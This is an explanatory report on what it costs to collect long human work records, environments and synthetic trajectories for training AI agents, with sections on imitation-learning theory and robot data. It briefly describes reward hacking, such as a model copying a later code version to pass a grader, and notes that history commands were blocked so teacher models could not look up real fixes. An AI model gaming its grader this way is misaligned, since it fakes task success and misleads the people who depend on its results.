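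A simulated company is less realistic, though. On day 14 of the weather-station project, a real user demanded the old output order because his own work depended on it. In a simulation, somebody has to play that user, and the only surprises will be ones the organisers thought of. People may also give up a bad design more readily when no customer is waiting and their jobs don't depend on the result. Kim doesn't discuss how much this matters. It would be worth testing, perhaps by comparing a simulated team's record with a real team's on a similar assignment.

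Kim reports no recordings. The paper plans a pilot of fewer than ten projects, after which a leading AI company would test whether the data improved a model. Part of the paper's case for urgency was out of date when it appeared. It cites METR's 2025 finding that models succeeded on under 10% of tasks that take people more than four hours, but METR estimated in May 2026 that the task length at which Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time was at least 16 hours of human work.

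Kim names results that would prove the plan wrong. One is that models trained on triadic data do no better on long tasks than models trained on ordinary logs of people using AI. Another is that reinforcement learning keeps producing gains at the pace of the previous year, which would make expensive recordings less valuable. METR's November results are consistent with both views, since models improved rapidly but remained weaker at judgment than at coding.

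### What a month of recorded work would cost

Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals as contractors for AI developers, offers a convenient price. It advertises average pay of $111 an hour, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS. METR's month has 167 working hours, so a person-month costs

167 × $111 = $18,537

in pay alone. Mercor then charges its clients more than it pays its contractors. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors, gives a mark-up of about 35%, though that figure dates from early 2024. Newer numbers suggest it still holds. Mercor pays out more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and by June 2026 its gross revenue was running at $2 billion a year, about 37% more. With a 35% mark-up, a person-month costs about $25,000.

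The table compares this with two other rates. The lower, $31 an hour, is the average for AI trainers of all kinds, according to pay data Mercor compiled from job sites. The higher, $250 an hour, comes from Kim's $1,000 for four hours, including the interview.

| Hourly cost | One person-month | 1,000 person-months | 20,000 people for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $31 (average AI trainer, no mark-up) | $5,200 | $5.2 million | $1.2 billion |
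| $111 (Mercor's average pay) | $18,500 | $18.5 million | $4.4 billion |
| $150 (Mercor's average plus 35%) | $25,000 | $25 million | $6 billion |
| $250 (Kim's estimate with interviews) | $42,000 | $42 million | $10 billion |

A thousand month-long records would cost a large AI developer very little. The pay alone would be less than Mercor already pays its contractors in five days. The last column covers the 20,000 people who would need more than four years to make a million records, according to the earlier calculation. Their cost fits the scenario in *AI 2027*, in which the leading company pays "billions of dollars for human laborers to record themselves solving long-horizon tasks".

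These estimates assume one person does each project alone and every recording is usable. If half the recordings were unusable, each usable one would cost twice as much. A simulated company costs more per project because several people work on it. At $150 an hour, Kim's smallest simulated company, with four people working for one week, would cost $24,000, and the largest, with six people working for three weeks, would cost $108,000. A pilot of nine mid-sized projects would cost about $540,000.

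A developer could lower some costs by recording the people who write software it needs anyway, since it would pay extra only for the recording and interviews. It could also pay open-source programmers for recordings and interviews about work they already planned to do. Simulated companies don't offer this saving, because nobody needs the products they make.

### Finding people who can give a month

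Finding contractors for a thousand person-months of work may be harder than paying them. Lora Kelley reports in a New York Times article, reprinted in The Star as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), that Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, or an hour and a quarter of work at the advertised average rate. If these figures are right, most contractors treat the work as a sideline. One doctor told Fast Company that his rate matches his medical pay and that he could double his income by working for Mercor full time, which suggests that he still practices medicine.

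To make a month-long record, someone has to work on one project for most of every day, and an experienced engineer with a secure job would probably want more than $111 an hour to leave that job for a month. Recording 20,000 people full time would take about three times as many hours as Mercor now buys from its whole workforce.

Rates are already rising. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor claimed an average of $86 an hour, and the advertised figure has since risen 29%. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says the average is now nearer $125 and that AI companies want three to four times as many experts as he can supply. Specialists can cost more. Mercor offers doctors $110 to $250 an hour, so a month of one doctor's work would cost $18,000 to $42,000 in pay. Lawyers get $60 to $150 an hour.

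### Why nobody knows how many records to buy

The total cost depends on how many records are needed, and estimates range from a few thousand to a million or more. The direct way to narrow that range is to train a model on increasing numbers of records and see where the improvement levels off. Kim recommends that sellers of training data run this test on a small open model, with sets of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000 items.

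Testing sets of different sizes to find out how many records are enough is routine when data is cheap. For Kim's four-hour recordings, the largest set would cost $50 million. For month-long records at $25,000 each, the smallest set would cost $25 million and the largest $1.25 billion, so the test could cost nearly as much as buying the records needed. Kim also suggests a cheaper way to check whether a supplier understands its data. Before any training, the supplier predicts how much the buyer's test scores will rise, and a good supplier should be right to within one or two percentage points. A supplier probably couldn't make that prediction for month-long records without having trained on some first.

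If software, law and a hundred other occupations each needed their own 1,000 records, the cost would rise from $25 million to about $2.5 billion. A small model might need more records than a large one, or fail to learn from long records at all, so a disappointing test on a small model would be inconclusive.

### What developers pay for environments

Prices are much better documented for environments, which already had a well-established market when Kim proposed recording people. For the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed nine people in early 2026 and got written answers from nine more. The 18 worked at environment start-ups, leading AI companies and smaller new ones. Some of them sell environments and may overstate prices, but buyers gave similar figures.

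An environment might be a copy of a code project at a particular moment, an imitation travel website, or a working replica of a spreadsheet program. One task in the spreadsheet replica might be to make a table of revenue by region. A replica of an office program can hold hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds only one.

| Purchase | Price according to Barber and Denain |
|---|---|
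| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | $20,000, rarely |
| A copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A supply contract | $300,000 to more than $1 million a quarter |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

Exclusive tasks cost more because the supplier can't sell them to other AI companies. The interviews don't make clear whether the usual price range refers to non-exclusive sales. If it does, an exclusive task would cost between $800 and $10,000.

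The price of a task is often smaller than the cost of training on it. Mechanize, an environment company, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for every task. Barber and Denain infer that a buyer who saves money by choosing poor tasks may waste the computing used to train on them. Mechanize's engineers spend a week on each failure, which would cost $4,440 at Mercor's average pay, well above the usual price of a task. Its customers are presumably paying for something better than average, or for tasks they can use in several ways.

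The most expensive tasks on the market cost about $20,000, roughly the price of a person-month. Suppose a developer wanted an environment with a single month-long task that no model could yet solve. To be sure that the task was possible, the developer would have to pay a second expert $18,500 or more to complete it without help. That would bring the cost to about $20,000 before the developer had paid anyone to write the task or its grader. But if the developer recorded the expert's work, it would also own a human project record.

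### Hard enough to teach, but not too hard

A good task is neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Reinforcement learning depends on differences between attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Several interviewees wanted models to pass a task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts.

The chance of at least one success in n rollouts, when each succeeds with probability p, is

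P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 2%, 64 rollouts produce at least one success 73% of the time, and 128 rollouts do so 92% of the time. If p is 0.1%, even 128 rollouts have only a 12% chance of producing one, so a developer would usually pay for all of them and learn nothing. By the rough extrapolation given earlier, Claude Mythos Preview would succeed on about 9% of METR's tidy 167-hour tasks, which would be high enough. The rate is probably much lower for messier work.

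Buyers prefer tasks of varying difficulty, for example some that the model never solves, some that it solves 5% of the time and some that it solves 30% of the time. The unsolved tasks can become useful as the model improves, and buyers may discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Tasks can quickly become too easy. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for the supplier Surge AI, told Fast Company that he writes problems he is sure no model will solve for two years, then watches the latest version of ChatGPT answer them in half an hour.

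Interviewees' main worry was most often reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. In a coding environment made from the weather-station project, a model could look up the later version of the code and copy the time slices from it. Barber and Denain were told that closing such gaps takes many rounds of checking, though newer models try to exploit them less often. The second difficulty is keeping quality up as production grows. One founder said that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is.

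Graders also have trouble measuring good judgment. Many programs can pass the same tests, but an experienced engineer would prefer those that will be easier to change later. The disk database from day 8 would get full marks if nobody had thought to test its speed.

### How long the tasks are

The tasks on sale take much less than a month. *Fortune* described Mercor's contractors as checking AI systems on "micro-tasks" such as writing a financial memo or drafting a legal brief. Mercor's benchmark, APEX, began in 2025 with 200 cases in banking, consulting, law and medicine that take a professional one to eight hours each.

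Garg (2026) describes longer tasks in *Rethinking Environments for Long-Horizon Work*. He runs Theta Software, which sells environments, and reports that its finance tasks take people 15 hours on average, based on a sample of 50. A month of work is still eleven times as long.

Garg warns against comparing such averages between suppliers, because they depend on how experienced the people are and how the supplier timed them. Some tasks take people a long time but are easy for a model. Changing the colours throughout a huge workbook could take an analyst days, but an agent can do it with a short script. He argues that a long task is only useful for training if early decisions affect later ones. An agent that misreads a log at the start of an investigation may waste every later step, but a mistake in summarising one of forty separate files doesn't affect the others. By this standard the weather-station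 project is a good long task, because the choice of slices on day 10 made the trouble on day 14 worse.

APEX-Agents, which Mercor introduced in January 2026, is a step toward such tasks. Experts in banking, consulting and corporate law built simulated workplaces full of files and tools, then wrote assignments with criteria for client-ready work. At launch, every model tested completed fewer than 25% of the tasks, and the best agents reached 40% when given up to eight attempts. Later that year, Garg cited a score of about 57% on a single attempt at the banking tasks but didn't name the model. These workplaces only superficially resemble Kim's simulated companies, because Mercor's experts prepared the documents for an agent to use and there is no record of a team spending three weeks producing them.

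### Who supplies the experts

Most of the money goes through a few firms that recruit people and manage their work.

| Supplier | Latest annual revenue found | People on its books |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | About $2 billion, at the June 2026 rate | More than 100,000 |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion in 2024 | About a million (Contrary Research); hundreds of thousands (Dagens PS) |
| Turing | About $300 million, as of early 2025 | More than 3 million programmers |
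| micro1 | $100 million, at the December 2025 rate | Not published |

These revenues include the money the firms pass on to their contractors, so they overstate the firms' own income. Mercor's revenue at least doubled in the four months before June 2026, from $760 million a year according to the news site Bianet, or $1 billion according to Dagens PS. Investors valued Surge at $25 billion in 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). All four firms serve AI developers directly, and some AI companies also build environments themselves to avoid suppliers' margins and keep their plans secret.

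In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and five million tasks, ignoring the cost of the simulated programs around them. The same sum would buy about 40,000 recorded person-months.

Even a billion dollars is small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Ten thousand month-long records, at $250 million, would add little more than 1% to that, while a million records, at $25 billion, would exceed it. A developer's willingness to pay therefore depends heavily on how many records it thinks it needs, but any leading company could afford to try the first few thousand.

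### Contractors who let AI do the work

Suppliers worry that their experts will secretly have a chatbot do the work. One researcher told Barber and Denain that it is hard to know whether contractors are "just using LLMs", and described motivating and checking them as the grunt work of the business. An environment task written by an AI model may be too easy or wrong. The problem is worse for recordings, because the buyer pays $25,000 for a record of human work and gets a synthetic trajectory that it could have generated itself.

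This is easier to catch in a screen recording than in a finished document, but it isn't always clear what counts as cheating. Engineers now use AI assistants in their ordinary work, and Kim wants to record them doing so. Forbidding AI would give a buyer a purer record of human judgment, but under conditions that fewer engineers still work in, while allowing it risks training on long stretches that another model wrote. Marking which steps came from the person and which from the assistant would help, and the editor logs in Kim's plan should make this possible.

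### Working against the clock

How suppliers manage contractors also affects what the records would contain. Bianet interviewed a communications expert, under the name Victoria, who worked on a contract for a leading AI company. Shortly after she started, the client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for any that ran over. The number of people on the project tripled, and tasks disappeared within seconds of being posted. Her billed hours fell from 20 a week to a total of three over her last two weeks.

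A contractor who loses her pay if she exceeds the time limit won't spend days 6 to 9 building a disk database that might fail. She will choose the safe approach and hide her doubts, and the recording will show a smooth path to an acceptable result. Developers can already get records like that in large numbers. To collect records that include detours, a supplier would have to pay by the hour, tolerate slow weeks and pay for projects that people sensibly abandoned.

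The developer would also have to keep people on one project. A screenwriter told Longreads (2026) that she was hired and dismissed on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, often without warning. Another of Bianet's interviewees worked for two years on a project for the search company Yandex before his team of 30 learned by email that it was over. Mercor says it tries to give workers as much notice as possible. Still, if a client ends a contract in week three of a four-week project, the developer doesn't get a record of the outcome, which a model needs to learn whether the earlier decisions were good.

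Disputes over pay are common, though most of what is public comes from workers' own accounts and unproven lawsuits. Fast Company cited a reviewer who said a platform had closed their account over alleged cheating, with $3,000 of work unpaid. According to Bianet, the supplier Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time and intrusive screen monitoring. Surge faces lawsuits over wages.

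Mercor faces claims that it misclassifies its workers as independent contractors, in a case that also names OpenAI. If the workers won, Mercor could owe them overtime and benefits, which Contrary Research thinks could wipe out its margin. A supplier that chooses a person's project and records their screen all day for a month might find it even harder than Mercor to argue that the person is an independent contractor.

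Security is a further cost, and buyers may underestimate it. In April 2026 contractors filed several lawsuits against Mercor after a breach at an outside company exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of their computers. A thousand person-months of screen recordings would contain far more of this material, including any private messages and passwords shown on screen. Kim proposes removing sensitive details during recording and having people check a sample, which a supplier would have to pay for on top of the $25,000.

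## What do self-driving cars and robots show about costly demonstration data?

Developers of self-driving cars and robots had to make their own training data long before language-model developers began paying experts for it. The web already held trillions of words when researchers started training large language models, but it had no second-by-second records of how drivers used the wheel and pedals, or of how hard a hand grips a wet plate. Plenty of videos showed cars and hands, but without the commands that moved them. By producing these records themselves, engineers learned early which problems more demonstrations can and can't fix.

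### What fleets of cars recorded

A car can record its surroundings with cameras, and on some cars radar or laser scanners, while it logs the driver's steering, braking and acceleration. A model can then learn to predict the driver's action from the scene, a method researchers call behaviour cloning. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University used it to train a small neural network that steered a van. Nvidia did much the same in 2016 with about 72 hours of driving, and in 2018 a team at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, used 30 million examples, equal to about 60 days of driving.

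Waymo's own cars, with trained safety drivers, had covered some 20 million miles of public road by 2020. Tesla relied on its customers, who by April 2024 had driven more than a billion miles with the company's Full Self-Driving software switched on. Uploading all that video would have been impractical, so Tesla's engineers wrote triggers, which are conditions that make a car save a short clip and send it in. Examples include hard braking and a driver doing something different from what the software, running in the background, would have done. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work at the time, said in 2021 that 221 triggers had helped to assemble a training set of a million clips of about ten seconds each. That comes to roughly 2,800 hours, a tiny fraction of the time the cars had been driven.

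Most of the remaining footage was of little use because ordinary driving is repetitive. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death, so a billion miles of average driving includes about a dozen deaths. Less serious surprises are also rare. If a mattress falls off a lorry in front of a car once in a million miles, a log of 100,000 miles has only about a 10% chance of including this, and a model needs more than one example.

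Recording more driving doesn't solve the other problem, which is drift. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their logs hardly ever show how to get back from the edge. A model that steers slightly wrong soon reaches a position that no driver demonstrated, where its next action is likely to be worse. The Waymo team found that, because of this drift, copying 30 million examples was not enough. The team shifted the car's position in recorded drives and added simulated collisions so that the model could learn to recover. Nvidia had earlier mounted extra cameras to the left and right of the centre one and labelled their pictures with the steering that would bring the car back.

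These repairs took little effort because simple geometry gives the right correction, but nobody can calculate how to correct a project that has gone wrong by day 8.

### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how badly drift can hurt a model that copies an expert. Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations that the expert encountered. Then

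J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the total expected cost of the task. The square arises because a mistake can happen at any step, and in the worst case every later step goes wrong as a result. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost can reach 100² × 0.001 = 10. A learner that never recovers from its first mistake would lose about 5 on average, since that mistake tends to come halfway through.

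The remedy is to collect demonstrations in the situations that the learner itself gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, called their version DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and a model learns to copy the demonstrations.
2. The model attempts the task itself.
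3. The expert marks what the right action would have been at each point the model reached.
4. The researchers add these corrections to all the earlier data, train a new model on the whole set, and go back to step 2.

They tested it on two video games, a kart race and Super Mario Bros., where it did better than earlier methods. With enough rounds, the guarantee improves to

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

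plus a small constant. Here ε is the error rate in the learner's own situations, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. In the example above, the extra cost falls from 10 to 0.1 × u.

| Steps in the task | Copying alone, T²ε | DAgger, u = 1 | DAgger, u = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 50 |

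The total cost of a task can't exceed its number of steps, so by 1,000 steps the first formula no longer guarantees anything. The second formula helps only when u is small, meaning the expert can undo a mistake quickly. In the weather-station project, fixing the time slices took three days. If the engineer had instead deleted the only copy of the archive, no expert could have rescued the project, so u would be as large as the rest of the task and DAgger would have no advantage over copying.

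### When the square disappears

Fourteen years later, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that copying can do much better than the old bound suggests. Their result needs a learner that applies one policy throughout the task, instead of learning a separate one for each step, and an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. Training must also use the logarithmic loss, which raises the probability of the expert's action. Language-model developers already train this way. Under these conditions the extra cost is at most about

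T × log|Π| / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses between. The older analysis has T² in place of T.

The new bound requires far less data for long tasks. Suppose a developer has enough demonstrations of one-hour tasks and wants the same relative performance on 167-hour tasks. Under the older bound, the developer needs 167 times as many demonstrations, each 167 times as long, or about 28,000 times as many hours. Under the new one, the same number of demonstrations is enough, so the hours grow only 167-fold. If 1,000 examples were enough for hour-long tasks, 1,000 month-long records might also be enough, but only if the longer work doesn't need a more complicated policy, which it probably does.

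Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The gap between the copy's score and the expert's, as a share of the total score, did not grow as they made the tasks longer. Tests on simple text generation gave mostly similar but less clear results.

The condition that an expert always makes the same choice in the same situation is hard for people to meet. On day 4, one engineer drops the memory hypothesis and another measures for one more day, and both may be sensible. For experts who vary like this, Foster and colleagues showed that quadratic dependence on task length is unavoidable in general, although it disappears if mistakes are easy to recover from. They also found that, without further assumptions, no method that consults the expert during training can beat plain copying in theory. They still see value in expert corrections, which often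 help in practice, and suggest that existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

Learning from demonstrations may be harder for robots than for language models, because a robot picks a position or a force from a continuous range rather than a token from a fixed list. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially with task length even in simple, well-behaved systems, whereas with discrete tokens they grow at most polynomially. Demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path avoid the problem. Exponential growth is a worst case, and it did not occur with the simulated walker that Foster and colleagues used, which also has continuous actions.

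### Four ways to teach a robot's hands

Robot developers face the same drift with much less data. The newsletter Understanding AI describes the main ways to collect more, and most companies seem to combine them.

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot by remote control and the robot records every movement. The records are exact because they consist of the robot's own commands, but each operator needs a robot. For *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded the largest open collection, ABC-130K, on two-armed stations costing about $8,000 each. Its 134,806 recordings average 95 seconds and total 3,553 hours. They cover 195 tasks, such as folding paper planes and taking credit cards out of wallets.

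Head cameras are cheaper, since anyone can wear one while doing chores. In May 2026 the start-up Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free, with cameras under the brims of its cleaners' caps. *An F1 aerodynamicist just raised $55m to teach factory robots* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by July Shift's parent company was paying 20,000 people in 15 countries to film themselves. Inc. Russia, summarising a Business Insider investigation, reports that the number has since passed 35,000. Shift pays up to $30 an hour and has paid about $10 million in 2026, less than $300 a person. Rates elsewhere are far lower. *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (Hürriyet Daily News) describes a woman in Chennai who earns 250 rupees, a little over two dollars, for an hour of video of her housework.

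Video doesn't show how hard fingers press, so some companies give people gloves or exoskeletons with sensors. Mecka AI began with a phone app for filming daily activities and now develops helmets and gloves that measure grip force.

Simulation needs no human recordings, and it works well for walking. Understanding AI reports that nearly every maker of humanoid robots now trains them to walk by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Handling objects is harder, partly because simulators model friction, cloth and liquids poorly. It is also hard to learn from scratch. In a 2017 simulation, a robot hand needed 50 hours of training to learn to hammer in a nail, even when researchers rewarded it for each small step, and its grip was awkward. With 25 human demonstrations to start from, it learned in about six hours and hammered better.

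Vineet Velmurugan, who heads robot learning at the data company Encord, told Business Insider that customers who used to order 1,000 hours of labelled recordings now ask for 10,000 or 100,000. Paying people $10 an hour to film 100,000 hours would cost $1 million, while paying Mercor's office experts for the same number of hours would cost about $11 million.

Estimates of the total data needed are enormous and come from people who sell it. Velmurugan thinks that a household robot requires five times as much video as YouTube holds, or about 12 billion hours. Instawork, another supplier, estimates that the industry collected about 100,000 hours in 2024 and a million in 2025, according to Business Today's *India's new AI export could be human motion data*. It also says that 20 million hours would be less than 0.04% of what researchers believe they need. That implies a need of more than 50 billion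 hours, at least four times Velmurugan's figure. Siddharth Ramakrishnan, an investor at Scale Venture Partners, says that nobody knows how much data reliable robots will take. Nobody knows how many project records are needed either, but robot developers have begun to measure how much data they need.

### Does more human video make better robots?

The most encouraging result comes from Nvidia. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, trained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video, with software tracking the wearer's hands, and then gave each model the same robot demonstrations for five tasks. Among the tasks were sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe. Average task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000, and each increase in data helped. The error in predicting human hand movements followed a neat formula:

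L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but L would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for this kind of error. D is presumably in thousands of hours. If so, the error falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range tested, and each doubling of the data reduces it by about 0.002. Reducing it by another 0.002 would take 20,000 more hours, and the next 0.002 would take 40,000 more.

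Later studies found smaller gains from human video. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, held the robot data fixed and increased the human video from about 18 hours to 1,850. They tested two kinds of model, each on 240 simulated kitchen attempts. One kind turns images and instructions directly into movements, and the other also predicts how the scene will look next. Both improved by five or six percentage points, or about 13 extra successes each. Taken separately, either gain could have been due to chance. More video made the models better at predicting where the wrist should move but gave no consistent gain for the fingers, where human and robot hands differ most.

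How developers label recordings can matter as much as how many hours there are. In *LAPT-Scale* (2026), a robot trained on video with labels for hand motion did well with 3,000 hours, but with 5,000 hours it did no better than one trained with no video. Models trained on the same amounts of video, but with labels that a model had inferred from the footage, kept improving.

| Study | Hours of human video | Robot performance |
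|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 → 20,000 | 0.30 → 0.71 (task completion) |
| Yuan and colleagues, direct model | 18 → 1,850 | 38.3% → 43.8% |
| Yuan and colleagues, scene-predicting model | 18 → 1,850 | 39.6% → 45.4% |
| *LAPT-Scale*, hand-motion labels | 0 → 1,000 → 3,000 → 5,000 | 55% → 58% → 75% → 55% |
| *LAPT-Scale*, inferred labels | 0 → 1,000 → 3,000 → 5,000 | 55% → 63% → 80% → 85% |

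Each percentage from *LAPT-Scale* is based on 60 attempts, so the sudden fall from 75% to 55% may be partly bad luck. On one task, which involved a cup, successes dropped from 20 out of 20 attempts to 8 out of 20.

Variety also seems to matter more than hours of video. Yuan and colleagues found that training on video from a single source gave 2.8 to 5.7 times the error in predicting wrist movement as training on a similar amount from a mixture of sources, although the two training sets may also have differed in robot data. They had also discarded about nine tenths of their original 18,000 hours of raw video. *Ego4WAM* (2026) likewise found that more hours don't always help, and that human video reduces the need for robot data but doesn't replace it. At a larger scale, *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that a model called Dyna-2 learned from a million hours of human video and kept improving.

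### Folding a box

The ABC project provides the clearest case for corrections. Its general model, trained on thousands of hours, never folded a cardboard box successfully. Each operator had folded boxes differently, which made the demonstrations hard to copy, so Allshire and colleagues recorded ten more hours under a strict procedure. After training on those, the model scored 24%. It had plainly learned what the job involved but couldn't make the small adjustments needed along the way.

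They then used DAgger, in which the robot folded by itself until it got into trouble and an operator took over and finished. Each round yielded only 1 to 1.5 hours of data, and operators supplied about 30% of it in the first round and 15% in the second. Allshire and colleagues call these corrections crucial to the good performance that followed. But training on the corrections alone made the model worse. The original demonstrations had been recorded inside a cage and the corrections outside it, so the model could respond to the surroundings instead of the problem.

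### How far the comparison goes

Project records would have several of the same problems. If only a tenth of the recordings prove usable, as with the video that Yuan and colleagues sorted, a usable month of expert work would cost $250,000 instead of $25,000. Recordings of people who never went wrong also wouldn't show an agent how to recover from a bad decision. So a developer might do better to let an agent run a project and have an expert step in when it goes wrong, especially if experts' hours are the main expense.

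Corrections are harder to time in a project, though. A robot operator sees the cardboard slip and takes over at once, but the trouble with the weather-station engineer's slices appeared four days after she chose them. An expert supervising an agent would have to either spot such a flaw in advance or let the agent carry on and correct the decision later, using knowledge that nobody had when it was made. A developer also couldn't ask experts to follow one strict procedure, as the box folders did, because the differences in their judgment are much of what the agent is supposed to learn.

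Robot companies are also waiting for a product that customers will buy and that collects data as they use it. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem because customers won't let robots work and collect data until the robots are useful, and the robots need that data to become useful. Tesla avoided the problem by selling cars that people wanted to drive anyway. Companies that sell software agents already have paying users, so their wait is shorter, at least for the kinds of work those users delegate.

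The biggest difference is the length of the examples. ABC-130K's 3,553 hours equal only 21 person-months of work, but they contain almost 135,000 attempts, each with an outcome within minutes. The same hours spent on month-long projects would produce 21 outcomes. Even the million hours that Instawork counts for the whole industry in 2025 would cover only about 6,000 such projects.

Language models do have a head start over robot models. The robot models in these studies build on networks that can already recognise a bottle but have learned almost nothing about moving fingers. A language model has been trained on countless descriptions of databases, deadlines and failed designs, so a project record might only need to teach it how to use that knowledge over several weeks. Zheng and colleagues report an encouraging parallel. They trained a model on 20,000 hours of human video, then on 50 hours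 of human demonstrations and 4 hours of robot demonstrations filmed from matching viewpoints. Given one robot demonstration and 100 human ones of shirt folding, it succeeded 88% of the time, while versions that skipped either earlier stage failed. But those 4 hours of robot demonstrations covered 344 short tasks, whereas 4 hours of a month-long project would cover only the first morning.

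## Can AI agents generate the long trajectories themselves?

A month of recorded expert work costs about $25,000. Shen and colleagues estimate that an AI agent can repair a small software bug and produce a complete trajectory for about 50 cents. Many teams that build agents therefore train them on synthetic trajectories, which AI models generate. A strong "teacher" model attempts many tasks, and a weaker "student" model learns to imitate the attempts through supervised fine-tuning. This works well for tasks that take a person minutes or hours, but trajectories of month-long projects are harder to generate.

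### Three ways to make a trajectory

Running the teacher in a real software environment gives the most trustworthy data. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, did this with about 27,700 software problems from four public collections. For each problem:

1. A server loads the project's code into a container, an isolated workspace with all the software that the project needs.
2. The teacher reads a description of the problem, writes some reasoning and chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file.
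3. The container carries out the action and returns the real result, including any error message.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the teacher submits a repair or reaches the step limit.
5. The project's tests show whether the repair works.

The teacher models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, had between 3 and 12 attempts at each problem. Song and colleagues blocked the commands that show a project's history, where a teacher might have found the real fix.

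This needed about 13,000 container images, and much professional work has no software environment to run in. A developer can instead have a language model imitate the environment. The agent acts one step at a time, and another model reads each action and writes the reply that a computer, website or customer might give. This costs little because there is nothing to install or maintain.

A developer can also ask a model to write the whole trajectory from a prompt, including the reasoning, the actions and the computer's replies. Zeng and colleagues reconstructed finished programs this way, then put the real file contents back in. *6GAgentGym* (2026) uses the method for managing mobile networks, where the usual simulator is slow. A teacher model sees a few trajectories based on real simulator runs and writes new ones in the same style. Another model, which has learned how networks respond, checks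 the new trajectories, and those that pass are added to the pool of examples for the teacher.

### Choosing what to keep

Researchers discard most generated trajectories before training the student. Song and colleagues trained on 12,567 of the 34,944 successful attempts from three of their collections, and on none from the fourth. They dropped all failures, then any successes with malformed commands, more than 80,000 tokens, or more than 100 turns (a turn is one action and its result). The overlong attempts were only about 5% of successes but could exhaust the training computers' memory. Finally, they dropped problems that the teachers always solved or never solved.

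The student, an open model called Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved under 10% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified before training and 57.8% afterwards. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 61.4%.

Shen and colleagues do without tests in SERA. A teacher changes a program, starting from a randomly chosen function, and describes the change in a pull request. It then tries to reproduce the change from the description alone. The score is the share of the original patch that reappears:

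r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

P₁ and P₂ are the sets of lines in the original patch and in the reproduction. The method works with any codebase, so they could generate more than 200,000 trajectories. For about $2,000, including training, they produced an agent that solved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified with a context window of 32,000 tokens and 54.2% with 64,000.

In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) select single steps instead of whole attempts. They planted about 140,000 artificial bugs in 77 projects and kept 60,000 of them. At each step, the teacher model proposes several actions, such as inspecting a file, editing it or running a test. A checker with access to the hidden tests and the bug's location scores each action, adding points for progress and subtracting them for length and repetition. The highest-scoring action becomes the next step. After the repair succeeds, another pass deletes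 the unnecessary steps.

### Making the tasks longer

Long trajectories require long tasks, and a task can take many steps without being difficult. *WRIT* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, points out that asking for more actions mainly adds decision points, so its tasks require the agent to gather a lot of evidence before making a single change. *ToolSpace* (2026) first finds long sequences of tool calls that run correctly, then derives a task from each and keeps only those that replay from the start and pass every check.

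The most ambitious of these systems is TerminalHorizon, which writes tasks for agents working at a computer's command line. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*. It starts with what they call challenge-guided synthesis:

1. AI agents research a real professional problem and build a task from it, with an environment, a sample solution and a grader.
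2. Another agent, which has seen none of this preparation, attempts the task.
3. The system compares what that agent did with the work that the task was meant to require.
4. If the environment had already done some of the work, the system rebuilds it and tests it on an agent again.

In one task, an agent had to correct measurements from a radio telescope. The first version came with a tool that did the mathematical fitting, so the agent passed without doing the fitting itself. After the system removed that function, the next agent had to write its own fitting program and revise it when the errors stayed high.

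Progressive horizon expansion then adds requirements that depend on earlier results. In a task about planning a hotel event, for example, it added the closure of a hall. Moving lunch to the ballroom displaced the main session, which then needed a new room. This resembles the user's demand on day 14 of the weather-station project.

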